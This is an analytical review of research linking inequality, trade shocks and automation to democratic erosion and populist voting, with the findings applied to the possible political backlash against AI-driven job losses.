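Boix's count includes only outright breakdowns. In this century, elected leaders who weaken courts, the press and elections have threatened democracy more than military coups have. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied this slower process in 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a democracy as eroding if its leader had become less accountable both to voters and to institutions such as courts and parliament. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

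They then used each country's inequality to estimate the probability that the country was eroding in a given year. Their measure was the Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has it all.

| Inequality similar to | Gini coefficient | Predicted chance of erosion in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 26.4 | 4% |
| United States | 38.4 | 8.4% |
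| South Africa | the highest in the study | 31% |

The percentages are the chance of being in a period of erosion, not of entering one. Across the data set, countries were in such a period in about 9% of years, so a country as unequal as the United States has roughly the average risk. By Rau and Stokes's equation, a five-point rise in inequality from the American level would increase the chance to about 12%.

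Rau and Stokes found a positive link between inequality and erosion in more than 100 versions of their analysis. The link also held when they compared each country with itself over time, which makes it harder to explain by permanent differences between countries such as Sweden and South Africa. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than income inequality did. That matters for AI, which has so far increased shareholders' wealth much more than it has reduced workers' pay. Old democracies were no safer than young ones, and national wealth gave only uncertain protection. This is consistent with Boix's figures, because wealth may prevent coups without stopping an elected leader from packing the courts.

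The study can't prove that inequality causes erosion. It covers only 23 periods, relies on experts to judge the state of each democracy and ends before the AI boom. Schechtl (2025) still considers research on the question inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and look at income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes think that inequality contributes to erosion partly by dividing voters into hostile parties, since people who despise the other side will forgive their own side a great deal. But inequality predicted erosion even after they controlled for this hostility.

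In their account, the public has some power at first. Resentful voters elect a leader who promises to fight the elite, and that leader then weakens the institutions that voters could use to remove him. A successful backlash could therefore make the public weak.

### What populists do in office

Some of these leaders do share the gains. Rau and Stokes note that incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, two left-wing populists who also eroded democracy. On the right, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India have favoured more generous public spending than rival right-wing parties.

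Populist rule seems to have a high economic cost. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020. It compared each country with a weighted mix of others whose economies had developed in a similar way before the populist took office. After 15 years, GDP per person was about 10% lower than in the comparison mix. Populist governments also tended to reduce trade, make the economy less stable, and weaken courts and other checks on their power.

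Countries often elect populists when they are already in trouble, and no comparison group can fully correct for that. The average also covers very different governments, few of which came to power by attacking a new technology. A poor worker could still gain if she got more from a populist's redistribution than she lost from slower growth. But she would face the problem Acemoglu and Robinson described, because a leader who has weakened courts and elections can stop the payments without much fear of losing office.

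### The attacks of 2026

The attacks on Sam Altman's home and the shots fired at an Indiana councilman's house in 2026 were serious crimes that could have killed the people inside. But they are very weak evidence that the revolt these models describe has started.

Three attacks are too few to show a trend. If such attacks happen independently, three in a given period are compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per period. Two attacks on the same house may not be independent. The attackers may also have had motives besides anger about AI.

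A lone attacker also needs nobody's help, whereas a revolt in Acemoglu and colleagues' model fails unless many people join. A lone attack is therefore weak evidence of how many others would take part. The riots of 1830, in which English farm workers destroyed the threshing machines that were replacing them, were much better evidence of instability because they spread across much of the southern countryside. Comparable evidence today would be organised groups claiming responsibility for repeated attacks, or police refusing to stop them.

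Peaceful protest may be a better guide to political change. The Academy cites several studies of records going back to 1900, which found that countries were more likely to become democratic after large peaceful protests. Those countries were dictatorships, so the finding may not apply to an American county arguing about a data centre.

Isolated violence can do political harm even if it does not lead to a revolt. A councillor may change his vote out of fear rather than because residents persuaded him at a hearing, and one who resigns may be hard to replace. Governments can also use an attack to justify closer surveillance of peaceful campaigners, which would make it harder for campaigners to organise.

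## Whether trade shocks turned voters to populists

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Economists call the surge of Chinese imports into rich countries in those years the China shock. Competition from these imports closed factories in some towns, while shoppers nearly everywhere paid less for clothes, toys and televisions.

Trade shocks are the best-studied precedent for AI, and people draw opposite lessons from them. Those who expect a backlash see Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016 as a delayed response to losses that governments had ignored. Those who expect voters to direct their anger at people other than those who profit from AI point out that the winning campaigns attacked immigrants and foreign competitors far more than the Western companies that had profited from trade. Both sides assume that trade shocks changed how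 people voted, and researchers have spent a decade testing whether they did.

### How the studies work

Struggling towns differ from thriving ones in age, education and much else, so comparing how they vote proves little. But Chinese exports grew much faster in some industries than in others, and most towns had specialised in their industries long before. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, use this to measure how hard the shock hit each part of the United States. For every industry, they calculate

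(share of local workers in the industry) × (growth in Chinese imports ÷ size of the US market)

and add up the results. They take the local shares from 2000 and the size of the market from 1991, so later events can't affect either. The table shows the calculation for two invented towns.

| | Growth in Chinese imports, as % of the US market | Workers in Town A | Workers in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
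| Furniture | 10 | 7% | 2% |
| Food processing | 1 | 8% | 13% |
| Everything else | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Exposure, in percentage points | | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Town A's exposure is 7% of 10 plus 8% of 1. Both towns have 15% of their workers in factories, so Town A is more exposed only because of what its factories happened to make.

American imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. In a housing boom, people buy more sofas of every kind, so Town A would prosper even as its measured exposure rose. To exclude such effects, Autor and colleagues use only the part of import growth predicted by Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese sofas were selling fast there too, China had probably become better at making them. The researchers also adjust for each area's region, population and earlier votes.

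The results would still mislead if demand had boomed in all these countries at once, or if furniture towns were already moving to the right for a reason the researchers didn't measure. The method also only compares places with each other, so it can show that Town A moved further than Town B, but not how far the whole country moved.

### What changed in American politics

Autor and colleagues compare a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Their exposure differs by about 0.49 points, close to the difference between the invented towns. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the more exposed place.

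| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News's share of cable news viewing | +5.2 points | 2004–2012 |
| Donations from liberal donors | +35% | 2002–2010 |
| Donations from moderate donors | +12% (could be chance) | 2002–2010 |
| Donations from conservative donors | +23% | 2002–2010 |
| Turnout in elections to Congress | +2.6 points | 2002–2010 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | +11.8 points | 2002–2010 |
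| Republican share of the House vote | −0.5 points (could be chance) | 2002–2010 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | +0.9 points | 2000–2008 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | +1.0 point | 2000–2016 |

People in areas exposed to trade shocks switched from CNN and MSNBC to the conservative Fox News, but didn't watch more cable news overall. Republicans won more seats in these areas without winning more votes. This is probably because they gained in close races while Democrats gained in districts where one party was going to win anyway, though the estimates for these smaller groups of districts are imprecise.

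The shock moved majority-white and majority-minority areas in opposite political directions. Conservative Republicans gained where most adults were non-Hispanic whites. Elsewhere, the more exposed places became 21.5 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat by 2016, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities. Autor and colleagues suggest that people who felt poorer identified more strongly with their own group, or that groups competed for shrinking public budgets and backed politicians who seemed to be on their side. They warn that splitting the data this way makes false findings more likely.

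Several results in the table only just pass the usual tests of statistical significance, and a few narrowly fail the stricter ones. The researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They also mention a rival study by Che and co-authors, which found that Democrats gained votes in exposed counties during the 2000s.

None of these outcomes measures populism directly either, since a conservative Republican may be a conventional politician who wants lower taxes. The closest measure is membership of groups linked to the Tea Party, a right-wing revolt against the Republican leadership. More exposed districts were 9 percentage points more likely to elect a member of such a group, but that result could be due to chance.

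The presidential effect of one point is small, but the 2016 election was extremely close. Autor and colleagues calculate that if the shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and therefore the presidency. Their calculation assumes the shock affected the election only through local votes, but the shock may also have changed which candidates ran and what they promised.

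Other research found that members of Congress from districts exposed to trade shocks became more willing to vote for limits on trade, and that the effect was as large in safe Democratic seats as in safe Republican ones. Trade policy could therefore have become stricter even if no populist had won office.

### Brexit and western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied the same method to 167 British regions. They measured how much Chinese imports per worker grew between 1990 and 2007, using Chinese sales to the United States to isolate growth that came from China. Imports grew by an average of €320 per worker over five years. The figure was €60 in Camden and the City of London, and €750 in Leicester.

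When two regions in the same part of Britain differed by €140 (one standard deviation) in their exposure to the trade shock, the Leave vote was almost two percentage points higher in the more exposed one. The Gwent Valleys in Wales were much more exposed than the area around Cardiff, and the estimate predicts a gap of 4.5 points between their Leave votes. The actual gap was 16 points, so most of it had other causes.

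Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why* gave a much larger estimate. It attributed to imports at least 18 points of the 28-point gap in the vote between inner London and the Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire area. But at two points per standard deviation, even the difference in import exposure between Camden and Leicester would explain only about 10 points. The smaller estimate is more credible because it comes from comparing regions only with their neighbours, so it doesn't treat everything unusual about London as an effect of trade.

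Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, so a shift of two points could have changed the result. Colantone and Stanig found that people in service jobs reacted to the shock about as strongly as factory workers, although Chinese goods did not compete with them directly. Retired people were the exception. A hairdresser in a declining town may keep her job but still see shops close and her customers' children move away. Political scientists call it sociotropic voting when people vote on the state of their area or country rather than their own finances.

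Although the Leave campaign talked a lot about immigration, regions with more immigrants or more recent arrivals were no more likely to vote Leave. The published version of *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), however, reports a link between the Leave vote and immigration from countries that had recently joined the EU. *Who voted for Brexit*, by Becker, Fetzer and Novy, also found that Leave did better where the number of these immigrants had grown faster. The researchers could not tell whether people objected to competition for jobs and housing or to social change.

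In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They scored each party's manifesto for nationalism, then used the parties' vote shares to estimate how nationalist each district's voters were. Districts in more exposed regions moved towards nationalist parties and the right in general, and gave more votes to the radical right.

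Colantone and Stanig think workers who lost from trade passed over left-wing parties because they no longer believed those parties would deliver the generous welfare state that could compensate them. Companies and capital can move abroad to avoid the taxes that would pay for compensation, and politicians can drop their promises once trade is open. A party that offers to keep imports out doesn't have to raise those taxes, even if its policy makes the country poorer overall.

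### Votes changed more than opinions

Voters seem not to have changed their minds much about globalisation. In *The Backlash Against Globalization*, Walter (2021) compared surveys in 15 countries from 1995, 2003 and 2013 and found no clear trend. People had become more doubtful about the benefits of free trade but also less keen to limit imports. Over the same years, radical right and Eurosceptic parties won a growing share of the vote, and governments slowed or stopped opening their economies further.

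Walter attributes much of the difference to politicians. Many voters had disliked globalisation for years, but no major party shared their view until new parties emerged. The parties available also affect which way angry voters turn. In Italy, votes from people hurt by trade shifted from the radical right to the Five Star Movement, which was hard to place on the left or right.

Steady opinion polls would therefore be a poor sign of political calm over AI. But polls already show widespread worry about AI, and politicians on both the left and the right are competing to represent worried voters. With trade, that stage came many years after the imports.

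### What 36 studies found together

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 36 studies of whether economic insecurity causes populism. Import competition was the most common subject, and others included automation, spending cuts and debt. All 36 studies reported a link, and several concluded that insecurity explained about a third of the recent surge in populism. *Does economic hardship really explain populism*, an essay on these results, accepts that populism is partly economic but argues that the effect is weaker and less consistent than it looks.

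The essay's two main criticisms are that only 28 of the 47 estimates for import competition were clearly positive, and that the average partial correlation fell from 0.058 to 0.016 after the researchers corrected for publication bias. The partial correlation measures how strongly insecurity and populism go together once other factors are taken into account. Publication bias arises because journals prefer striking results, so weak ones are more likely to stay unpublished.

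These numbers measure different things, which is why they seem to conflict. The 36 studies contained 144 separate estimates, an average of four each. Of these, 96 were clearly positive, 7 were clearly negative and 41 were too uncertain to classify as either. A study counts as finding a link if at least one of its estimates is clearly positive.

The count of 28 out of 47 is also stronger evidence than it sounds, because if imports had no effect, chance alone would produce only about one clearly positive estimate in 47. The estimates aren't independent, and publication bias raises the count, but it is hard to explain such a large difference this way. Some of the other 19 estimates probably reflect real differences between voters. If a shock pushes white voters to the right and other voters to the left, as seems to have happened in the United States, separate estimates for the two groups will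 have opposite signs.

The one-third figure is a share of the growth in the populist vote. Suppose a party rises from 6% to 15% and the economic shock accounts for 3 of the 9 points. The shock explains a third of the rise but changed only 3 votes in 100. Knowing how exposed a person's town was would help very little in guessing how she voted.

The partial correlation is no guide to the size of an effect. It comes from the formula

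*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

where *t* is the estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty and *df* is roughly the number of observations. A result that only just counts as significant has a *t* of about 2. With 1,200 observations that gives a correlation of 0.058, and with 15,600 it gives 0.016. The same strength of evidence therefore produces either number, depending on the size of the sample.

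The fall in the correlation from 0.058 to 0.016 still matters because it shows that smaller, less precise studies reported stronger links. The figure of a third comes from individual studies, and nobody has corrected it for this bias, so the true share is probably lower. But as the essay acknowledges, it would be wrong to cut that figure by the same proportion as the correlation, to a tenth.

The meta-analysis includes 100 estimates for right-wing populism but only 15 for left-wing populism, 6 of which were clearly positive. A left-wing revolt against rich owners is one of the main possibilities with AI, and the trade studies provide little evidence about how likely it is.

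### Economic losses and cultural fears

The political scientist Diana Mutz made the best-known case against the economic explanation. In 2018 she compared interviews with the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. People whose finances had worsened were hardly more likely than others to switch to Trump. She argued that his new supporters felt their status was threatened, because white Americans were on course to become a minority and the United States seemed to be losing its dominance to countries such as China.

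The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data and concluded that economic interests could have mattered at least as much as status. Mutz treated hostility to trade and to China as signs of threatened status, but workers could hold the same views because they feared for their wages.

The British evidence suggests another reply. If people vote on the state of their area, their own finances are the wrong thing to measure. Mutz could then be right that Trump's new voters had not become poorer, and Autor and colleagues could also be right that his party gained where imports had done the most damage. The evidence about individuals is mixed. Walter notes that in exposed regions, unemployed people and manual workers were no more likely than their neighbours to vote for nationalist parties or for Brexit. She adds that surveys measure people's values fairly precisely but their economic interests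 only roughly, which makes culture look like the stronger influence when researchers compare the two.

An economic loss can also affect votes by changing cultural attitudes. In the British data, the import shock made people more hostile to immigration, and their views on immigration strongly predicted whether they would vote Leave. Once Colantone and Stanig took those views into account, the shock itself predicted very little, but because the shock had helped shape those views, this result doesn't favor the cultural explanation over the economic one.

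Suppose, for example, that imports add two points to the Leave vote, and 1.8 of them come from people who have turned against immigrants. A researcher who compares only people with the same views on immigration will find an effect of 0.2 points and may wrongly conclude that trade hardly mattered. In an article from Bocconi University, where they both worked, Colantone and Stanig said that British voters had "shot the wrong target".

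*The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"* (2018) examines the effects of import competition across western Europe. In regions with more import competition, people became less liberal in their political views but did not change their ideas about how to bring up children. If the shock had made people more authoritarian in general, both should have changed.

Culture was still more than a side effect of economics. White and minority areas of the United States moved in opposite directions after the same kind of shock, so people's identities must have affected how they responded. Some voters may also have disliked immigration regardless of how the local economy was doing. The trade studies support the modest claim that economic losses intensified an existing cultural conflict and gave politicians more reason to exploit it.

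### How far AI resembles the China shock

Autor and colleagues think trade had such a strong political effect because a few industries and places bore most of the losses, while technological change affected rich cities as well as factory towns. AI looks more like earlier technological change than like trade, because many of the most exposed jobs are well-paid graduate jobs in large cities. If a law firm in Chicago stops hiring, nearby businesses still have plenty of other customers. AI would therefore be less likely to cause the decline of a whole community, which seems to have influenced the votes of even people who kept their jobs during the trade shocks.

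But workers exposed to AI don't necessarily lose from it, and Apollo found the sharpest slowdown in pay among the lowest-paid workers. If AI mainly hurts call-centre and clerical workers, the losses could fall on smaller cities that depend on a few large offices, which would make the effects more like those of trade. Data centres also hurt particular places, though mostly through higher bills and lost land rather than lost jobs.

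The China shock took most of a decade to build up, and exposed districts didn't become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, when it was largely over. By 2008, though, about four-fifths of the long-run shift towards Fox News had already happened, and donations from committed partisans had risen. If AI's effects come in the same order, people's choice of news and campaign donations will change before seats in Congress do. The delay might be shorter if AI displaces workers faster, because people who lose their jobs at the same time can see what they have in common.

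Imports also gave voters foreigners to blame, which mattered a great deal in Rodrik and Di Tella's experiment. Nationalists would find the leading American AI companies harder to attack in the United States than in Europe, where politicians could present AI as a foreign import that destroys local jobs. The trade precedent may therefore fit Europe better than the United States.

The voters exposed to AI are different as well. Many who lost from trade were factory workers without degrees, and radical right parties were already courting people like them. Urban graduates in the United States lean towards the Democrats. If they move further in the direction they already lean, as the minority areas did in Autor and colleagues' study, AI would strengthen the left of the Democratic Party more than the populist right.

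The trade studies also don't test whether voters were angry that shareholders and importers had gained. They measure what happened where people lost out, so they can't show whether a boom in share prices would anger people who had lost nothing themselves.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could adapt the same method to AI by combining each area's mix of occupations before ChatGPT with later declines in each occupation's pay or employment in other rich countries. Actual losses would be a better measure than exposure scores, which are rough. The hardest part would be separating the effects of AI from those of remote work, which changed many of the same office jobs at about the same time.

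If AI follows the pattern of the China shock, populist candidates should gain most in the areas with the largest losses, including among residents whose own jobs are safe. If only the people who lost work change their votes, wherever they live, AI will have political effects, but they won't follow that pattern. If votes do not change even after large losses, that will be much better evidence of a weak reaction than the survey experiments now provide.

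Interviewing the same people before and after a layoff could show whom they blame. In the British case, import competition made people more hostile to immigrants. If clerical workers who lose their jobs to software also turn against immigrants, and their opinion of AI companies doesn't change, they will again have blamed people who didn't cause the loss. If they turn against the companies instead, the trade studies will have been a poor guide to the politics of AI, even if they were right about trade.

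## Whether losing work to machines changes how people vote

Earlier machines may be a better guide to the politics of AI than trade is. As with AI, a worker's own employer usually bought the machine, and some of her colleagues may have benefited from it.

### The threshing machines of 1830

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers spent much of the winter beating grain out of its husks by hand, which earned them up to half their winter income. With a horse-driven threshing machine, one worker could do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year alone. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

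The labourers had other grievances too. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had enclosed common land where many families once kept a cow. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, identified parishes with machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

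Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were unruly for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth used soil type to address this problem. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, though they had been no calmer in earlier decades. This pattern is hard to explain unless the machines helped cause the riots.

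The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of more than six extra riots per recorded machine, which seems far too high when the average parish had 0.3 riots. But most machines were missing from the records. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had an advertisement for one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine, recorded or not, led to roughly 0.7 extra riots.

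Unemployment did not have to be very high for riots to break out. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Whether people could find other work mattered more. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, probably because labourers could leave for the factories. Caprettini and Voth consider this result only suggestive. If it is right, slow hiring in the rest of the economy would make job losses from AI more likely to cause unrest.

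Hardly any of the workers who rioted against machines during Britain's Industrial Revolution could vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if they had been able to vote. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 14% and working hours grew by 20%. Wages then rose by 123% over the next 60 years. Workers with the vote might have stopped the use of machines long before they benefited from them.

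### Railways and the People's Party

American farmers of the 1890s did have the vote, and many used it to back the People's Party against the established parties. The party wanted the government to coin silver freely so that prices would rise and debts would be easier to repay. Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026), in *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, link this revolt to a new technology, the railways. They calculated how much the lines built between 1870 and 1890 exposed each county to competition from all the others by making transport cheaper. In counties where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the party's share of the vote in the 1894 elections to Congress was nearly 3 percentage points higher.

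The effect was concentrated in counties that specialised in a few crops, where competition hurt many people at once. The case is more like the China shock than like threshing machines, because the railways brought in cheaper wheat from other farmers rather than replacing farmers' labour. It is still useful because these voters, like today's opponents of AI, blamed a domestic elite.

The revolt was also short. The main parties adopted several of the populists' demands, voters believed the main parties, and the People's Party dissolved. Anelli and colleagues argue that governments then had the money and institutions to win back trust and today's governments don't, which may be why modern populism has lasted longer. Their data cover only the 1890s, so this comparison with the present is a conjecture.

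### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Factory robots spread through western Europe from the 1990s. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied how people in 13 countries voted between 1999 and 2015. Robots create winners and losers in the same town, so comparing towns, as the trade studies do, could miss much of the effect. Comparing people by their current jobs would not work either, because a man who would once have built cars may now deliver parcels, and that job would not show that robots had affected him.

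The researchers therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done before the robots came, from the person's age, sex and education and from the jobs that existed in the region at the time. Exposure is

(chance of working in each occupation × how easily machines can do it, added up) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Suppose a region once had two kinds of work: assembly, with an automation score of 0.8, and everything else, with a score of 0.2. A man who left school at 16 would have had a 50% chance of working in assembly, so his score is 0.5. A woman with a degree would have had a 5% chance, so hers is 0.23. If robots then spread twice as fast, both scores and the gap between them double.

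Researchers at Bocconi University found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, given that average support for these parties was about 5%. In the Nord region of France in 2002, where exposure was especially uneven, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

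The main weakness is that the measure depends on age, sex and education, which affect votes in other ways. Men without degrees in industrial regions may have moved to the radical right for unrelated reasons that grew stronger as robot use rose. Reassuringly, the result held after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. As with Brexit, allowing for views on immigration may hide part of the effect.

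### Why the left did not gain

Left-wing parties gained nothing from exposure to robots, and the mainstream left may have lost votes, even though workers who lose out to robots might be expected to support parties that promise to tax the winners and share the money. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, cites two studies in which people in easily automated jobs did want the government to do more about inequality.

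The 2019 paper offers several explanations. As with trade, promises of compensation no longer sounded credible, especially once the financial crisis left governments short of money. Social democratic parties had moved closer to the centre on welfare and lost touch with industrial workers. Nationalist parties offered protection in very general terms, and some proposed taxing companies that used robots. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspects the decline of trade unions also mattered. Unions had long connected factory workers to the left, and robots reduced the number of workers unions could easily reach. He was still collecting data to test this idea.

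Automation may also turn people against immigrants directly. In an experiment that the 2019 paper describes, people had to decide whom a company should lay off. They chose more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was new labour-saving technology than when it was a general restructuring.

Some of these explanations apply to AI better than others. Unions are weak in most of the office jobs that AI affects, and voters may again doubt that anyone will compensate them. But unlike earlier automation, AI has well-known owners whom the left can blame.

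### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey and colleagues asked whether robots helped to elect Donald Trump. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how much its exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015, then compared the Republican share of the vote in 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties. The table shows how much more the Republican share grew in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. All the figures except the first come from multiplying Frey and colleagues' estimates by the gap in exposure between the two counties.

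| What the comparison allows for | Extra Republican gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 |
| Population, jobs, industries, offshoring and Chinese imports | 0.8 |
| All of these, comparing only counties in the same state | 0.4 |
| The same, with exposure predicted from each area's industries in 1980 | 0.9 |

The researchers also tried to predict American exposure from the spread of robots in ten European countries. With every adjustment included, this method was too imprecise to be useful. Likely effects ranged from below zero to several times the largest figure in the table.

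Their best-known claim is that Trump would have lost if robot use had barely grown in the years before the election. The claim rests on the 0.9-point estimate. They call this their most conservative estimate of its kind, but the simpler estimate in the row above is less than half as large. The table shows what both estimates imply for the three states that decided the election if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. A minus sign means that Hillary Clinton would have won the state.

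| | Trump's actual lead | Lead using the 0.9-point estimate | Lead using the 0.4-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22% | −3.75% | −1.4% |
| Wisconsin | 0.76% | −0.26% | 0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72% | −0.01% | 0.4% |

Even with the larger estimate, Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, which she needed to win the election, by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With the smaller estimate, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton instead, and Trump would still have become president. The evidence that robots moved some votes to Trump is fairly good, but it can't show that they decided the election.

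These effects are also too large to come only from people whom robots replaced, so they must also come from people who still had jobs. The two counties in the comparison differ by 0.66 robots per thousand workers. The 2019 European paper cites an estimate that each extra robot in an American area reduces employment there by about six workers. At that rate, the more exposed county would have lost about four more jobs per thousand workers. If everyone who lost one of those jobs had switched from the Democrats to the Republicans, the Republican share would have risen by at most about 0.4 points.

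Many displaced workers knew that technology had contributed to their job loss. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 without jobs, which Frey and colleagues cite, 35% said technology was one reason they were not working, while 32% blamed jobs going overseas. In a 2017 survey, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs companies could give to machines. But hardly anyone mentions machines when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. People may know that they lost their job to a machine and still not think of it as something politicians could change.

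### Workers who keep their jobs but lose standing

The political scientist Thomas Kurer argues in *The Declining Middle* (2020) that robots can change the votes of people who are still employed because these people care about their place in society, not just their wages. He used surveys that question the same people year after year in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and looked at those in routine jobs, such as machine operators and clerks. Those who kept these jobs were drawn to right-wing populist parties, while those who became unemployed were more likely to withdraw from politics.

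A clerk who has kept her job may earn as much as she did ten years ago. But her employer no longer replaces colleagues who retire, her skills carry little prestige, and her children will not do the same work. She has lost status relative to the graduates she works with. A party that promises to restore an older order offers her the prospect of regaining that status, which unemployment benefits can't.

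Kurer's finding suggests that the dispute over economic and cultural causes is partly artificial, because a job provides both an income and a social position. A survey question about whether someone's finances have worsened will miss much of what the clerk has lost. However, people who stay in declining jobs may be older or more attached to tradition than those who leave, and so closer to the populist right to begin with. Following the same people over time helps less than usual here, because researchers have no clear before and after to compare when someone stays in the same job.

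A study of 11 countries by Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny also found that people in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). Many of these voters feared moving down in society. The radical right gained most of its votes from the mainstream right, so automation may have shifted votes within the right more than between right and left.

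Kurer's theory fits what economists have measured so far in jobs exposed to AI. Apollo found that pay growth had slowed in the most exposed occupations but employment had not clearly fallen. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts at a lower rate still counts as employed, and she may feel the loss of her craft more than the loss of income. If people like her react as the clerks and machine operators in Kurer's research did, AI could change votes before it raises unemployment.

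It is less clear how graduates would vote. The trade precedent suggests that they might move further left. But *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, which uses a 2022 international survey, finds that graduates who felt vulnerable to technology were more likely to support right-wing populists and less likely to support the left. Their views on social policy explained only a small part of this. The survey measured feelings at a single point in time, and populist politics may itself make people feel vulnerable. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that graduates will respond to a loss by voting as graduates usually do.

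### What people expect from AI

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked who would win and lose from AI, including how it would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), sorting people statistically by their pattern of answers produced four groups. One group expected AI to lower prices, improve products and help workers do their jobs. At the other extreme, a significant part of the public expected it to harm consumers and replace workers.

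People who saw AI as a threat preferred measures that would delay job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers to adapt, for example through retraining. These beliefs also followed party lines. Borwein and her co-authors conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. But people often take their views on a new subject from the party they already support, so the survey can't show that beliefs about AI would change anyone's vote. If the two sides already support different parties, a campaign about AI might mostly energise existing supporters.

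Experiments are better at showing what changes people's minds, and their results are mixed. General warnings about AI have usually had little effect on policy views. The main exception is the experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors, in which people who watched AI do their own work became keener to tax and regulate it, but not to redistribute income in general. That matches the survey by Borwein and her co-authors, in which people who felt threatened wanted to slow the change more than they wanted help adapting to it. By contrast, people who received help from AI in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues wanted fewer limits on it and a more generous welfare state. People who have seen some of the gains from AI may therefore be more likely to support sharing them.

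This pattern is not consistent across studies. The European studies found that workers at risk of automation did want more redistribution, and research on American workers has found the same. Workers may want both restrictions and redistribution, and their answers may depend on which policies a survey offers them. Workers who have just watched software do their jobs may also see a tax on automation as a way to keep those jobs, and welfare payments as a sign that they have already lost them.

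### Jobs weighed against prices

Magistro and colleagues tested whether people would accept job losses in return for cheaper goods. They gave 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which companies used generative AI or moved work abroad. The scenarios varied in their effects on jobs and prices, so the researchers could measure how much weight people gave to each.

Prices mattered at least as much as jobs in every scenario. People, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring, though Republicans' and Canadians' views varied more. The preference for AI fits the older finding that jobs lost to foreigners cause more anger than jobs lost to machines. The importance of prices suggests that the political danger of AI depends partly on whether it makes things cheaper. Companies that use AI to cut costs but keep their prices high would give voters little reason to accept the lost jobs.

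The experiment probably makes lower prices look more powerful than they would be in an election, because participants knew exactly how much jobs and prices would change and what had caused both. Outside an experiment, a customer who pays 3% less for insurance cannot know that AI was the reason, while her neighbour knows why the insurer closed its call centre. People can more easily connect higher electricity bills to AI, because campaigners tell them every month that data centres are to blame.

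### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Surveys and experiments record what people say, but very few studies compare the spread of AI with actual votes. Antoniades and colleagues described such evidence as "scant" in December 2025, and their study is one of the first. They adapted the method of the trade studies, using millions of online job advertisements to measure how much the share listing AI skills had grown in each American county. They compared this growth with the change in the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024.

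Counties where AI hiring grew faster shifted towards the Democrats relative to other counties, the opposite of what happened with robots. Where the AI share of vacancies grew by one standard deviation, or about one extra advertisement per thousand, the Democratic vote was 3.4 percentage points higher. The effect was about 5 points in areas that leaned Republican and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

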